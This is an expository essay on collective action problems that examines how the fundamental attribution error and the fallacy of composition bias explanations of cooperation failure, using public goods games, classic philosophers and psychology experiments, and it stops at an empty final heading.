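# Human Nature, Institutions and Collective Action: Two Reasoning Errors in Policy Debate

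## Collective action problems and the two explanations of failure

In a collective action problem, each member of a group gains by not contributing, or by waiting for others to contribute, even though all would be better off if everyone contributed. Farmers who share an irrigation canal face one when the canal needs clearing, and so do countries that share an atmosphere. Philosophers described such problems centuries before the name existed. The best-known modern treatment is *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which the economist Mancur Olson argued that having a common interest does not by itself make people act on it.

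When a group fails at such a task, observers tend to explain the failure in one of two ways. Some blame human nature, on the grounds that people are selfish or short-sighted. Others blame the group's institutions, meaning the formal or customary rules that set out who may do what and what happens to those who break them. Observers who blame human nature will appeal to people's consciences or give up on them, while those who blame institutions will try to change the rules. Two reasoning errors, the fundamental attribution error and the fallacy of composition, can bias observers towards blaming human nature before they have looked at the evidence.

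### A public goods game

Economists study these problems with the public goods game, an experiment in which players keep money or put it in a pot that is multiplied and shared equally. Take four players who hold 20 tokens each. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it four ways, so every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, whoever put it there. A player therefore earns:

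20 − own contribution + 0.4 × pot

If all four give everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If no one gives anything, each keeps 20. If three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the pot holds 60 and pays 24 to each player. The three contributors end with 24 each, and the fourth ends with 24 + 20 = 44.

| Players who give all 20 tokens | Pot | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns |
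|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 80 | 32 | – |
| Three | 60 | 24 | 44 |
| Two | 40 | 16 | 36 |
| One | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| None | 0 | – | 20 |

A player who switches from giving everything to giving nothing gains 12 tokens, whatever the others do, and each of the other three loses 8. This is free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without paying a share of its cost. Players who care only about their own tokens will all give nothing and earn 20 each, although they would earn 32 each if everyone gave everything. That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. A player who alone gave everything would earn 8 instead of 20.

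The game has the three features that the philosopher Garrett Cullity, in *The Free Rider Problem* (2025), listed as the source of the incentive to free ride. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute (24 of the 32 tokens, when everyone gives). Each contributor gives up more than the contribution returns to them, here 1 token against 0.4. One member's decision has little effect on what the others do. Cullity also separated cases where people must contribute something from those where they must restrain themselves, as with limits on pollution, though the arithmetic is much the same for both.

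This reasoning predicts what players will do if they want only tokens. In experiments, people usually contribute more. Third Bit's *Not So Selfish After All* (2026), a blog post on the research, puts typical first contributions at between 40 and 60 per cent of their tokens. Four players who each gave half would each earn 26 tokens.

### Human nature and rules in the classic texts

People who think that cooperation fails because of human nature often turn to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), he found three causes of quarrel in the nature of man: competition, distrust and glory. He argued that where no common power keeps people in awe, they live in a war of every man against every man. But his argument also depends heavily on the situation people are in. Some people enjoy conquest, so a person who would gladly live "at ease within modest bounds" cannot last long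 on defence alone and has to strike first. Hobbes also denied that he was insulting anyone. He wrote that a householder who locks his doors shows the same opinion of his fellow citizens, and that "neither of us accuse man's nature in it."

Hobbes's solution is for each person to give up the right to take whatever he likes, provided that others do so too, because a man who disarmed alone would make himself prey. (He would be the single contributor in the table, with 8 tokens.) Hobbes held that "covenants without the sword are but words," so a sovereign is needed to assure each person that the others will keep their promises.

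The Scottish philosopher David Hume came closer to the modern problem in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow that they own in common, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he does not do his part. A thousand people could not, because they would find so complicated a plan hard to coordinate and harder to carry out, while each looked for a pretext to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Group size alone changes the incentive, and Hume did not suppose that the thousand were worse people than the two. If a thousand players shared the pot in the game above, with the same multiplier, a token would return 0.0016 to its giver instead of 0.4.

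Hume traced the trouble to a weakness in human nature, the preference for what is near over what is distant and better. He saw that this makes it puzzling that people would ever accept rules forcing them to choose the distant good. His answer was that a man deciding what he will do in a year chooses the greater good, because neither option tempts him yet, and so people can bind themselves in advance. They "cannot change their natures", but they can change their situation. Doing this for everyone is impracticable, so they do it for a few, the magistrates, who have an immediate interest in seeing justice done. Magistrates remain ordinary people, and Hume expected some of them to neglect even that interest and turn cruel. He defended resistance to tyrants on that ground.

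Two writers later in the century went further and argued that institutions could make use of bad motives. *The Federalist No. 51* (1788) is an essay defending the proposed American constitution. Both Alexander Hamilton and James Madison claimed it, and the editors of Founders Online, an archive of the period's papers, think the evidence favours Madison. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and if angels governed, no one would need to control the government. He therefore argued that the constitution should give each branch the means and the personal motive to resist the others, so that rival interests make up for "the defect of better motives."

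In the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace*, Kant (1795) responded to the claim that a republic would need a nation of angels. He argued that even "a race of devils" could solve the problem of organising a state, provided that they were intelligent. The devils all need common laws, but each is secretly inclined to exempt himself from them, which is free-riding. A good constitution sets their private intentions against each other so that they behave in public as if they had no such intentions. Kant also argued that good morals result from a good constitution rather than produce it.

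Madison and Kant accept nearly all of the pessimist's view of motives and still expect good rules to work. The game supports their view up to a point. If players are fined 0.7 tokens for every token they keep, a player who keeps a token gains 0.6 but loses 0.7 to the fine. Four entirely selfish players will then give everything and earn 32 tokens each, even though their motives haven't changed.

Someone must watch the players and collect the fines, though, and paying that person is one more contribution that each player would rather leave to the others. This is the second-order problem, the collective action problem of setting up and enforcing the rules that would solve the first one. Kant only asserted that the problem "must be capable of solution", and he looked to war and discord to push people into states. Madison's device does not carry over easily either. A senator has a personal stake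 in resisting a president, but a person who confronts a greedy neighbour on a shared pasture bears all the unpleasantness and gets a small share of the grass.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to all, where each herdsman asks what he would gain from adding one more animal. He receives all the proceeds from its sale, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so his loss is only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, then another, and every other herdsman reasons the same way until the pasture is ruined.

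Hardin wrote that each man is "locked into a system that compels him to increase his herd", though people often cite the essay as proof that human beings wreck whatever they share. He thought appeals to conscience were worse than useless, because they also imply that anyone who complies is a simpleton who stands aside while the rest help themselves, and because in the long run they weed out the people who respond to them. He was writing chiefly about population, where people with tender consciences would have fewer children, and he extended the claim to every commons without showing that a fisherman who holds back leaves fewer descendants. He wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", and his examples were as mild as taxes and parking meters.

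In a later encyclopedia article for Econlib, also titled *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin narrowed his claim to *unmanaged* commons, which he said end in ruin when goods are scarce. Some old English pastures survived, he wrote, because custom limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals. He also gave human nature a more specific role. In the Hutterite colonies, North American religious farming communities that hold goods in common, shame keeps people working until a colony approaches 150 members, after which they begin to give less and ask for more. Hardin attributed this limit to human psychology, but the article gives no figures for it.

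The political scientist Elinor Ostrom objected to the word "locked". In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), she pointed out that the police keep prisoners apart so that they cannot talk, whereas people who share a pasture or a fishery can meet and change the rules themselves. Her field studies found many groups that had done so. She argued that theorists who took the trap for granted went on to assume that only outside officials could free people from it. But she also recognized that many groups had struggled and failed, and that handing a resource to the government, private owners or local bodies may also fail.

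### What "rooted in human nature" can mean

It is hard to sort these writers into those who blame human nature and those who blame institutions. Hobbes and Hume start with human nature and end with institutions, while Hardin blames the system but also distrusts everyone in it. The sorting is hard partly because "the failure is rooted in human nature" can mean at least three different things.

The boldest claim is that no rules could produce cooperation. None of the writers above believed it. Hume considered whether the weakness might be "incapable of any remedy" and spent the next pages arguing that it was not. A single group of ordinary people cooperating under rules is enough to refute the claim in its general form, and such groups have built public bridges.

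A more careful claim is that cooperation fails where no rules support it. This is Hobbes's view, and Hardin's later view about scarce goods. On this view, both human nature and the absence of rules cause the failure, since angels would need no rules. A reformer can accept this. The claim may be too strong, because players with no enforcement still put about half their tokens in the pot at the start. Hume also thought that small societies with few possessions could live for a long time without government, though never without customary rules about property and promises.

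The remaining claim is that human dispositions, meaning lasting traits such as selfishness or willingness to cooperate, limit which rules work. Hardin's 150 Hutterites are an example, if he was right about them. Madison made a similar claim when he warned against any design that needs angels in office. This claim is not a reason for despair, and designers can use it when choosing rules.

### What "solved by institutional design" can mean

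Institutional design means choosing or changing rules to change what people do, and the claim that it solves collective action problems needs the same treatment. In its strongest form, the claim is that suitable rules can bring any group to cooperate. Kant came closest to this view, though his claim was about intelligent beings who need a state. The strong claim is hard to test because when a group fails under one set of rules after another, a believer can always reply that nobody has yet tried the right set. Its defenders must also explain how a group that cannot cooperate would come to adopt the rules that would make it cooperate.

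Another claim is that rules explain most of the *differences* between groups. Suppose one village clears its canal and the next village does not. A trait that all people share cannot explain the difference, because both villages have it. This favors the institutional explanation, but the villagers may also differ in how much they trust one another, and the more trusting village may have better rules for that reason. To tell whether the rules or the people explain the difference, researchers have to change the rules while the people stay the same, or compare different people under the same rules.

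The weakest version is that rules help some groups. This is almost certainly true, and denying it means going back to the claim that no rules could ever work.

Only that claim about human nature contradicts the institutional side. The others are compatible, so a person can believe that cooperation collapses without rules, that dispositions limit the choice of rules, and that rules explain most of the variation between groups. Disputes go wrong when someone defends a modest claim and then acts on a bold one, for instance by showing that an unregulated fishery collapsed and concluding that regulation is pointless. Institutionalists make mistakes too. Third Bit criticizes Hobbes and Hardin for assuming the worst of people, but then makes its own claim about human nature by concluding that building governance is "something humans are rather good at".

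### Two reasoning errors

The fundamental attribution error is to give too much weight to a person's disposition, and too little to the situation, when explaining what the person did. For example, a visitor to a flat with a filthy kitchen might see one of the six flatmates leave a pan in the sink. He makes the error if he puts this down to her laziness and gives too little weight to the full sink and the lack of a cleaning rota.

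Now suppose that all six really are lazy. If the visitor concludes from this alone that the household cannot keep a clean kitchen, he commits the fallacy of composition, which is to infer that a group has a property merely because its members have it. The inference fails because six lazy people can split the cost of a cleaner.

Both errors have long had critics. Hardin warned that no one can judge an act from a photograph, because whether a man killing an elephant harms others depends on the whole system in which he acts. Hume called government "one of the finest and most subtle inventions imaginable" because it is made up of men with every human weakness and yet, as a whole, escapes those weaknesses to some degree.

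An argument that contains one of these errors may still have a true conclusion. The tenant with the pan may be lazy, and her previous flatmates could perhaps confirm it. The six may never hire the cleaner. Exposing the error removes one reason for believing the conclusion, but there may be better ones.

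## From a bad outcome to bad character: the fundamental attribution error

Suppose a village calls on its farmers to clear an irrigation canal and one man stays at home. A neighbour who has dug all day decides that the man is selfish. The neighbour doesn't know that the water rarely reaches the man's field, or that the man came last year, found only three people there and lost a day's wages. Most of the villagers might have stayed at home in his position. The neighbour can infer that he is selfish only if they would have come anyway.

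*The Correspondence Bias*, a research review by Gilbert and Malone (1995), divides judgements of this kind into four stages. The observer notices the situation, forms an expectation of how people behave in it, perceives what the person does, and compares the two. If the person did what almost anyone would do in that situation, the observer has learned nothing about him in particular. Psychologists call this rule the discounting principle. People violate it when they infer a disposition from behaviour that the situation can explain, an error called "correspondence bias". Many psychologists also call this error the "fundamental attribution error", though some reserve that term for one explanation of it, that people underestimate the influence of situations.

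### The assigned essays

The best-known evidence comes from three experiments on political opinions, which Jones and Harris (1967) reported in *The Attribution of Attitudes*. In the first, 51 students at Duke University read a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, presented as another student's exam answer. The essay either defended or criticised Castro, and the exam question either let the writer choose a side or assigned one. The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). The readers' own attitudes averaged about 32.

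| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |

If the instructor's order fully explained the essays, readers should have given both groups of assigned writers the same score, but they scored them 21 points apart. The order did cut the gap in half, so readers did not ignore it, although some retellings suggest they did. The gap also fell in the second experiment, from about 35 points to 18, with 97 students and a debating team whose adviser assigned the sides. In the third, students heard recorded speeches for or against racial segregation and knew that the speaker had received a list of ready-made arguments. For a speaker from the North, the gap fell from 52 points to 30, on a scale from 15 to 105.

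Inattention does not explain these results, since readers of an assigned pro-Castro essay in the second experiment rated the writer's freedom at only 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Jones and Harris also had some readers write an assigned essay before judging someone else's, but this had no systematic effect on their judgements.

Readers had some reason to infer a writer's attitude from an assigned essay, though, because the instructor fixed the side but not the arguments. A writer who found good arguments for Castro might have had some sympathy for him. Jones and Harris raised this possibility themselves and left open whether the readers showed an irrational bias or responded to cues that a better procedure would remove. Carleton College's *Possible Explanations* describes a related objection from the psychologist Arthur Miller, that students may assume researchers would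 not ask them to judge a writer from an essay unless the essay revealed something. Jones and Harris had in fact told their readers that the study was about whether people can make valid judgements from very limited information.

### The quiz

Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz (1977) designed a situation whose effect was easier to see. They arbitrarily assigned people to be questioners or contestants in a mock quiz and asked the questioners to write hard questions from their own obscure knowledge. The contestants got only 4 out of 10 right, according to 1cademy's *Quizmaster Study Findings*, a study aid. Contestants and onlookers then rated the questioners as more knowledgeable, while the questioners did not rate themselves higher. Yet if the experimenters had swapped the roles, the same contestants would have been asking the hard questions.

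In an article from Stanford University, Ross recalled that being questioned and later asking the questions taught him how much depends on who "sets the agenda". In a 1977 paper, *The Intuitive Psychologist and His Shortcomings*, he named the fundamental attribution error and argued that it is a general tendency which causes much social misunderstanding. As Gilbert and Malone explain, he also thought it accounted for the appeal of social psychology, because readers who underestimate the influence of the experimental situations find the famous results surprising.

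The quiz result is better supported than its explanation. Gibbins and Walker (1996), in *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect*, reproduced it in Australia but suggested that the players were following a norm of modesty. Under that norm, a contestant who has just failed in public should not claim to be cleverer than the questioner, and the questioner should not gloat. Modesty does not easily explain the ratings given by onlookers, who were not rating themselves.

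Another possibility is that onlookers allow for the questioner's advantage but misjudge its size. *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*, by Walker, Christenfeld and Vul, tested this in five studies and found that onlookers' reasoning was consistent with this explanation. The onlookers' estimates of the advantage were also surprisingly accurate. These findings weaken the usual reading of the quiz, in which people look at the performance and forget the roles. They do not make the original ratings accurate, because when roles are assigned by chance, questioners as a group should know no more than contestants.

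### Where the inference goes wrong

Gilbert and Malone argued that the bias has several causes, one for each stage of the judgement. The simplest is that observers don't know about the pressure. The person may be responding to something only they remember, such as a threat, a promise or last year's empty canal bank. Even an observer who knows the facts may not know how they look to that person. A farmer who believes that nobody else is coming has the same reason to stay at home whether or not the belief is true.

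Observers can also know about the pressure but underestimate it. The psychologist Steven Sherman asked students to predict whether they would agree to write an essay against their own views, and nearly three quarters said they would refuse. When he asked students to write one, about two thirds complied. People who wrongly believe they would have refused will think worse of those who agreed.

The third cause is odder, because knowing the situation beforehand makes the judgement worse. Melvin Snyder and Arthur Frankel (1976) showed people a silent film of a woman in an interview. Viewers who were told in advance that she was discussing sex saw a great deal of anxiety in her ambiguous movements and concluded that she was an anxious person. Viewers who learned the topic only afterwards made allowance for it and judged her less anxious by nature. Similarly, someone who expects greed on an unregulated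 pasture may see greed in a herdsman who is only moving his animals.

Finally, observers may jump to a conclusion about character and then fail to correct it. Daniel Gilbert, Brett Pelham and Douglas Krull (1988) showed people a silent video of a nervous woman, with subtitles giving the topics of her conversation. Viewers with no other task made allowance for embarrassing topics when judging her character. Viewers who also had to memorise the topics did not, even though they knew what the topics were, because memorising took up the attention they needed to correct their judgement.

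Krull (1993) later found that whether observers consider character or the situation first depends on what they want to know. People trying to understand the situation draw a conclusion about it first, then correct for the person's character. When they are busy, they skip that correction and attribute too much of the behaviour to the situation. People therefore do not always start with character when they judge behaviour.

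### The Wall Street Game

None of these experiments was about cooperation, but *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) tested the same idea with the prisoner's dilemma. This is a two-player relative of the public goods game, with the same incentive to free-ride, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Players made this choice over several rounds. The researchers told some of them that they were playing the Wall Street Game and others that it was the Community Game, and changed nothing else.

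They ran one experiment with American college students and another with Israeli pilots. People who knew the players, including the pilots' instructors, predicted from the players' reputations who would cooperate and who would defect. But players with a reputation for cooperating were no more likely to cooperate than players with a reputation for defecting. The name of the game had far more influence than the predictors expected, both in the opening round and over the whole game. Among the students, roughly two thirds cooperated in the opening round when it was called the Community Game, and roughly one third when it was called the Wall Street Game.

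The game's name probably changes what players expect of each other, even though it doesn't change the payoffs. A player who expects the other to defect has a reason to defect that has little to do with greed. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do and stop if they do not. Someone who watched only the Wall Street Game would have seen mostly defection and might have concluded that these students were selfish. Had they watched the Community Game instead, they would have thought much better of students from the same pool.

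Under each name, some players cooperated and others defected, so something besides the name affected their choices. The experiment therefore does not show that dispositions are unimportant. A reputation earned in a dormitory or a squadron may also reflect friendliness or good manners, which could be poor guides to how someone plays for money. The predictors could not identify the relevant trait. They put too much weight on their evidence for it and did not expect changing two words to matter as much as it did.

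Observers who take part in the game can also misjudge other players because their own behaviour is part of everyone else's situation. Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski (1970) had students adopt a cooperative or a competitive aim, play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and judge their partners' aims. Competitive players often mistook cooperative partners for competitors. A cooperative player who meets a competitor soon starts to defect in self-defence, and the competitor overlooks his own part in causing the defection. Competitors therefore come to believe that nearly everybody is competitive, while cooperators, who see both kinds of behaviour, expect people to differ. Someone who stops contributing because he thinks the rest of the group are free-riders can lead them to stop contributing too.

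### What one defection tells an observer

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, what an observer should infer from a defection depends on how the observer views the situation. Suppose that 30 of 100 people are selfish and always defect. The other 70 are cooperative, but the situation is so discouraging that 80% of them, or 56 people, defect as well. An observer who sees one person defect is therefore looking at one of 86 defectors, of whom 30 are selfish. The chance that this person is selfish is 30/86, or 35%, up from 30% before the observation.

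Now take an observer who believes that cooperative people defect in this situation only 10% of the time. By his reckoning there are 7 cooperative defectors and 30 selfish ones, so the chance is 30/37, or 81%. In general, if *p* is the share of selfish people and *q* is the rate at which cooperative people defect:

P(selfish, given one defection) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

| How often cooperative people defect here (*q*) | Chance that a defector is selfish, if *p* = 30% |
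|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 80% | 35% |
| 100% | 30% |

Both observers start with the same opinion of human nature, see the same act and calculate correctly. They reach different conclusions because they disagree about *q*, which describes the situation. In the last row, everyone defects, so a defection carries no information about character. This is the only row in which the discounting principle applies in full.

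The mistake gets worse when the second observer looks at everybody. He expected 37 defectors and counts 86. He could decide that he was wrong about the situation. But if he still assumes that only 10% of unselfish people defect, he has to raise his estimate of how many people are selfish to 84 in every 100 (those 84, plus about a tenth of the remaining 16, make 86). His estimate has nearly tripled, though his arithmetic is correct. He can't discover the mistake from the count alone, since 30 selfish people in a bad situation and 84 in a mild one produce the same number of defectors.

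### Is it an error at all?

The table also suggests a defence of Jones and Harris's readers. If not everybody would obey an order to praise Castro, an essay that praises him is some evidence about its writer. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, argued that psychologists had judged the readers against the wrong standard. They had illustrated that standard in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world* (2015). If a phone won't charge and the socket is dead, there is no reason to think the phone is broken too. An instructor's order is weaker than a dead socket because some students refuse such orders, so a student who obeys is at least not hostile enough to Castro to have refused.

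Their model gives the situation a strength *s* and the person's disposition a strength *d*, and adds them to get the odds of an action:

log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *s* + *d*

Here *a* is the probability that the person acts. Their example is a visitor to a museum with a donation box. With nobody watching (*s* = 0), a visitor with *d* = 1 donates 73% of the time. If an attendant is watching and this raises *s* to 1.5, the figure rises to 92%. An observer who sees a donation estimates *d* from the act and the situation. If the average visitor has *d* = 0, a donation with nobody watching raises the estimate to 0.39. A donation under heavy pressure to give (*s* = 3) raises it only to 0.08, while a donation under equally heavy pressure not to give (*s* = −3) raises it to 0.75.

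For the Castro study, Walker and colleagues assumed that 88% of neutral students would write the assigned essay if ordered to. A perfectly rational reader would then infer an attitude from an assigned essay, but a weaker one than from a freely chosen essay, as the real readers did. The inference nearly disappears only if more than 98% would comply. Walker and colleagues chose these figures themselves, but a repeat of the Castro study by Michael Morris and Richard Larrick (1995) provides some independent support. Morris and Larrick asked readers how likely people were to obey. The readers answered 85% on average, and their conclusions about the writer were consistent with their own estimates.

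The defence also explains a result that is hard for Ross to explain. George Quattrone (1982) gave people an essay about legalising marijuana and told some of them that the writer already held the view it expressed. Those people still inferred that the experimenter had pressured the writer. A rational observer would expect both the writer's view and the pressure to have played some part, whereas someone who always overrated character could have explained the essay by the writer's view alone.

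This is a good answer to the charge that the readers reasoned illogically, but a weaker defence of their beliefs about situations. Walker and colleagues accept that people may misjudge particular pressures, and warn that simply assuming such misjudgements in a model would only rename the old bias. The observer who reached 81% was rational in their sense, but still badly wrong if the true value of *q* was 80%. Sherman's students, who mostly predicted that they would refuse, and the people who predicted play in the Wall Street Game were wrong in this way. Researchers could check both sets of predictions against what people did, so the result does not depend on which theory of logical inference one prefers.

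It is much less clear how often people make such mistakes outside the laboratory. Gilbert and Malone pointed out that social psychologists deliberately look for situations whose power people will underestimate, because other situations make less interesting experiments. People also make the opposite mistake. In a study by Lloyd Strickland (1958), people who had closely supervised a worker attributed too much of his honest work to their supervision and too little to his honesty. An official who attributes all compliance to inspections may be making the same mistake. The evidence shows that observers can misread a situation badly, but it doesn't justify assuming that they have done so in any given dispute.

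### A different claim about actors and observers

Textbooks often tie the fundamental attribution error to the actor-observer asymmetry, the claim that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. On this view, a farmer blames his workload when he skips the canal work, but blames laziness when his neighbour does. Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed the idea in 1971, and early experiments seemed to confirm it. Bertram Malle (2006) then combined 170 published tests and found practically no such asymmetry.

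The fundamental attribution error can occur without the asymmetry because it does not involve a comparison with oneself. A man who too hastily attributed his own absence to laziness would show no asymmetry but could still be making the error. Malle's result does count against one version of the error, the claim that observers generally prefer to *explain* behaviour by character. He thought it did not rule out another version, in which observers *infer* a lasting trait from what someone did in one situation. The Castro experiments tested this second version, which also describes the inference "he stayed away, so he is selfish".

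Studies of culture show a similar split. Joan Miller (1984) asked Indian and American adults to describe and explain something wrong that an acquaintance had done. The Americans more often cited the person's character and the Indians more often cited the context, which is good evidence that people learn part of the habit. Later studies found that people in collectivist cultures also infer attitudes and traits from behaviour constrained by the situation, even though they rely less on character when they explain it. The inference therefore appears to be more widespread than the tendency to explain behaviour by character.

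### When it is right to blame character

Sometimes the man who stayed at home really is selfish. The most useful evidence for this is what others did in the same position. If nine in ten of the farmers with dry fields and bad memories of last year turned up anyway, *q* is about 10%, and the neighbour is probably right to think him selfish.

Seeing how someone acts in a different situation also helps us judge their character. Suppose the man who skipped the canal work also refuses to help mend the well, which is quick, useful to him and popular with everyone else. Suppose also that 80% of cooperative people would have skipped the canal work, but only 10% would refuse to mend the well. If the two decisions are unrelated except through his character, the chance that he is selfish rises from 35% to 84%. A second absence from the canal would have raised it only to 40%.

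People also choose many of their situations. Gilbert and Malone use the example of a banker, whose job demands caution and formal manners. The job would explain the behaviour of someone assigned to it at random, but cautious and formal people are the most likely to go into banking. An observer who subtracts the effect of the job will underestimate how cautious bankers are. Similarly, the lack of limits does not fully explain the overgrazing of a herdsman who moved to an open pasture because he disliked limits elsewhere. If a situation lasts long enough, the behaviour it produces may also become part of a person's character. Ten years of failed canal days could leave a village with farmers who are distrustful by disposition.

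A mistaken judgement of character can still predict behaviour well. Gilbert and Malone describe a night manager at an inner-city convenience store who treats every customer with suspicion. A customer who concludes that he is a suspicious man will predict his behaviour accurately, because the customer never meets him anywhere else. The mistake would matter to an owner who decided against better locks and a second member of staff in the belief that the manager would be just as suspicious afterwards.

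## From individuals to groups: the fallacy of composition

Suppose the neighbour at the canal has judged everybody correctly, and every farmer in the village really is selfish. If he concludes from this alone that the village cannot keep its canal clear, he reasons like the visitor to the six lazy flatmates. The inference has a simple form:

Every member of the group has property P. Therefore the group has property P.

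Some arguments of this form work. If all the parts of a chair are wooden, the chair is wooden. But if all the parts are cheap, the chair may still be expensive, as with a designer chair made from ordinary planks. This example comes from *The fallacies of composition and division*, by the Dutch argumentation scholars van Eemeren and Grootendorst. They pointed out that both arguments rely on the same unstated premise, that what is true of the parts is true of the whole, and proposed two tests for it.

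A property carries over automatically from the parts to the whole only if it passes two tests. First, it must be absolute, meaning that we can tell whether a thing has it without comparing the thing to a standard. "Light" fails this test, because a machine built from light parts may still be heavy for a machine. Second, the property must not depend on how the parts fit together. Shape fails this test, because four triangles can form a triangle or a rectangle. So does being poisonous, because sodium and chlorine are both poisonous but table salt is not. The same tests apply to the fallacy of division, which is inferring that the members have a property merely because the group has it. For example, we can't infer from a cabinet's irresolution that its ministers are irresolute, because the cabinet may be irresolute precisely because they are all resolute and want different things.

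"Uncooperative" fails both tests. An uncooperative person refuses to make sacrifices for others. Whether such refusals make a group uncooperative, in the sense that its shared work goes undone, depends on how the group organizes that work. People also judge how cooperative a village is by comparing it with other villages, not with a single farmer.

However, the tests work only for someone who already knows how the parts combine. Most people know how the parts of a chair combine, but someone who knew no chemistry could not tell that "poisonous" depends on how the parts are arranged, and someone who knew little about villages could be just as unsure about "selfish". An arguer can use the tests to find the missing premise, but he still has to find out whether it is true.

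Scholars disagree about how often people commit the fallacy. *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014) quotes Howard Kahane's 1973 logic textbook, which called serious real-life examples "unusual". Economists of both left and right have taken the fallacy more seriously. Their subject is full of cases like the sports crowd, where one spectator can see better by standing up, but nobody sees better if everyone stands.

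### Dispositions and rules together

It helps to write the group's outcome as a function of two things:

outcome = *f*(members' dispositions, rules)

The rules here include who moves first, who can see what others do, and any penalties. Someone who commits the fallacy of composition infers the outcome from the members' dispositions without considering the rules. Someone who commits the fallacy of division infers the members' dispositions from the outcome, as if only one kind of member could have produced it.

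Group behaviour is often the sum of individual behaviour. If four players each put 5 tokens in a pot, the pot holds 20, whatever the penalties or the order of play. Inferring group behaviour from individual dispositions is harder, because the same disposition can lead to different behaviour under different rules.

### Shared interests and group action

In his 1965 book, Olson attacked a version of the inference that starts from people's interests instead of their character. Many political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it, much as an individual pursues her own.

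Suppose 1,000 dairy farmers would each gain £200 from a new law, and a campaign costing £50,000 would secure it. If every farmer pays £50, each ends up £150 better off. Suppose also that a partly funded campaign secures a proportionate part of the benefit. One farmer's £50 then produces £200 of benefit, which all 1,000 share, so he gets back 20p. Although all the farmers want the campaign, none has a selfish reason to pay for it.

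Now suppose one farmer owns half the cows and would receive half the benefit. Each pound he spends brings him £2, so he would pay the whole £50,000 to gain £100,000, and the small farmers would benefit without paying. The farmers are as selfish as before, but this time the law passes. Olson argued that, for this kind of reason, small groups and groups with one very large member are more likely to act, and that the large member tends to pay more than its share.

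Mancur Olson thought that large groups usually need compulsion or private rewards to get their members to contribute. American trade unions were among his examples. Workers voted by large majorities to make union membership compulsory, but most of them stayed away from union meetings. Someone who saw only the votes or only the attendance would have misjudged how much they cared about the union. Both choices make sense for a worker who is willing to pay dues if everyone else has to, but won't give up an evening for a meeting that will go ahead without him.

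Olson's reasoning does not show that large groups always fail. People in experiments give more than self-interest predicts, and Olson made exceptions for groups that use compulsion or private rewards. A reader who corrects the first fallacy of composition but forgets these exceptions commits another by concluding that selfish people cannot cooperate.

### Random traders in an efficient market

Economists had long attributed the efficiency of markets to clever traders, each trying to get the best deal. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers.

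*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes how Gode and Sunder compared two kinds of trading program with graduate business students, under five different patterns of supply and demand. Each market had twelve traders. Every buyer knew privately what each unit of an unnamed good was worth to him, and every seller knew privately what it cost her. Any trader could call out a price at any time, and a sale took place when a bid met an offer. The programs picked prices at random between 1 and 200, with no memory or strategy. One kind could pick any price in that range, while the other never picked a price at which it would lose money.

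They measured how much of the possible gain from trade each market achieved. The students reached about 99 per cent, as did the programs barred from trading at a loss. The programs without that limit did worse, and their prices never settled. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalled that he and Gode were convinced the result came from a software bug and spent months looking for it.

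A small example shows why random bids can work well. Two buyers want the same item, which is worth 100 to one and 40 to the other, and each bids a random amount between zero and what the item is worth to them. The first buyer bids above 40, and so always wins, 60 per cent of the time. In the other 40 per cent of cases she wins half the time, so she wins 80 per cent of the time overall. An auction that accepts the higher bid therefore usually gives the item to the buyer who values it most, although neither buyer is trying to achieve this. If both instead bid at random between zero and 200, she would win only half the time.

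A market of mindless traders is therefore not necessarily wasteful. Critics have disputed how much credit the market's rules deserve, however. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price among random traders can differ significantly from the price economic theory predicts. They then built programs with a simple ability to learn, which performed much more like human traders. Their objection concerns prices, but a market can get goods to the right people even when prices differ from the theoretical prediction.

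Gjerstad and Shachat raised a deeper objection in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. Gode and Sunder had treated the ban on losses as part of the market's discipline, but no real auctioneer knows what a good is worth to each buyer, so no auctioneer could stop buyers from overpaying. On this view, refusing a bad deal is a trait of the trader. The two sets of programs therefore had different traits but traded in the same auction, and the set that refused losing trades did much better. Sunder now describes the ban as a form of individual rationality so weak that it hardly differs from the budget limits that markets impose.

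The auction's rules and the traders' refusal to lose money together produced the efficiency. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeated the experiment and traced the result to a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules.

This is also only limited evidence about collective action problems, because both parties to a sale gain from it, while a contributor to a public good loses by contributing. In the four-player game described earlier, players who contributed at random would average 26 tokens each, which is more than clever and selfish players would get but still misses half the possible gain.

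### Two nearly identical crowds

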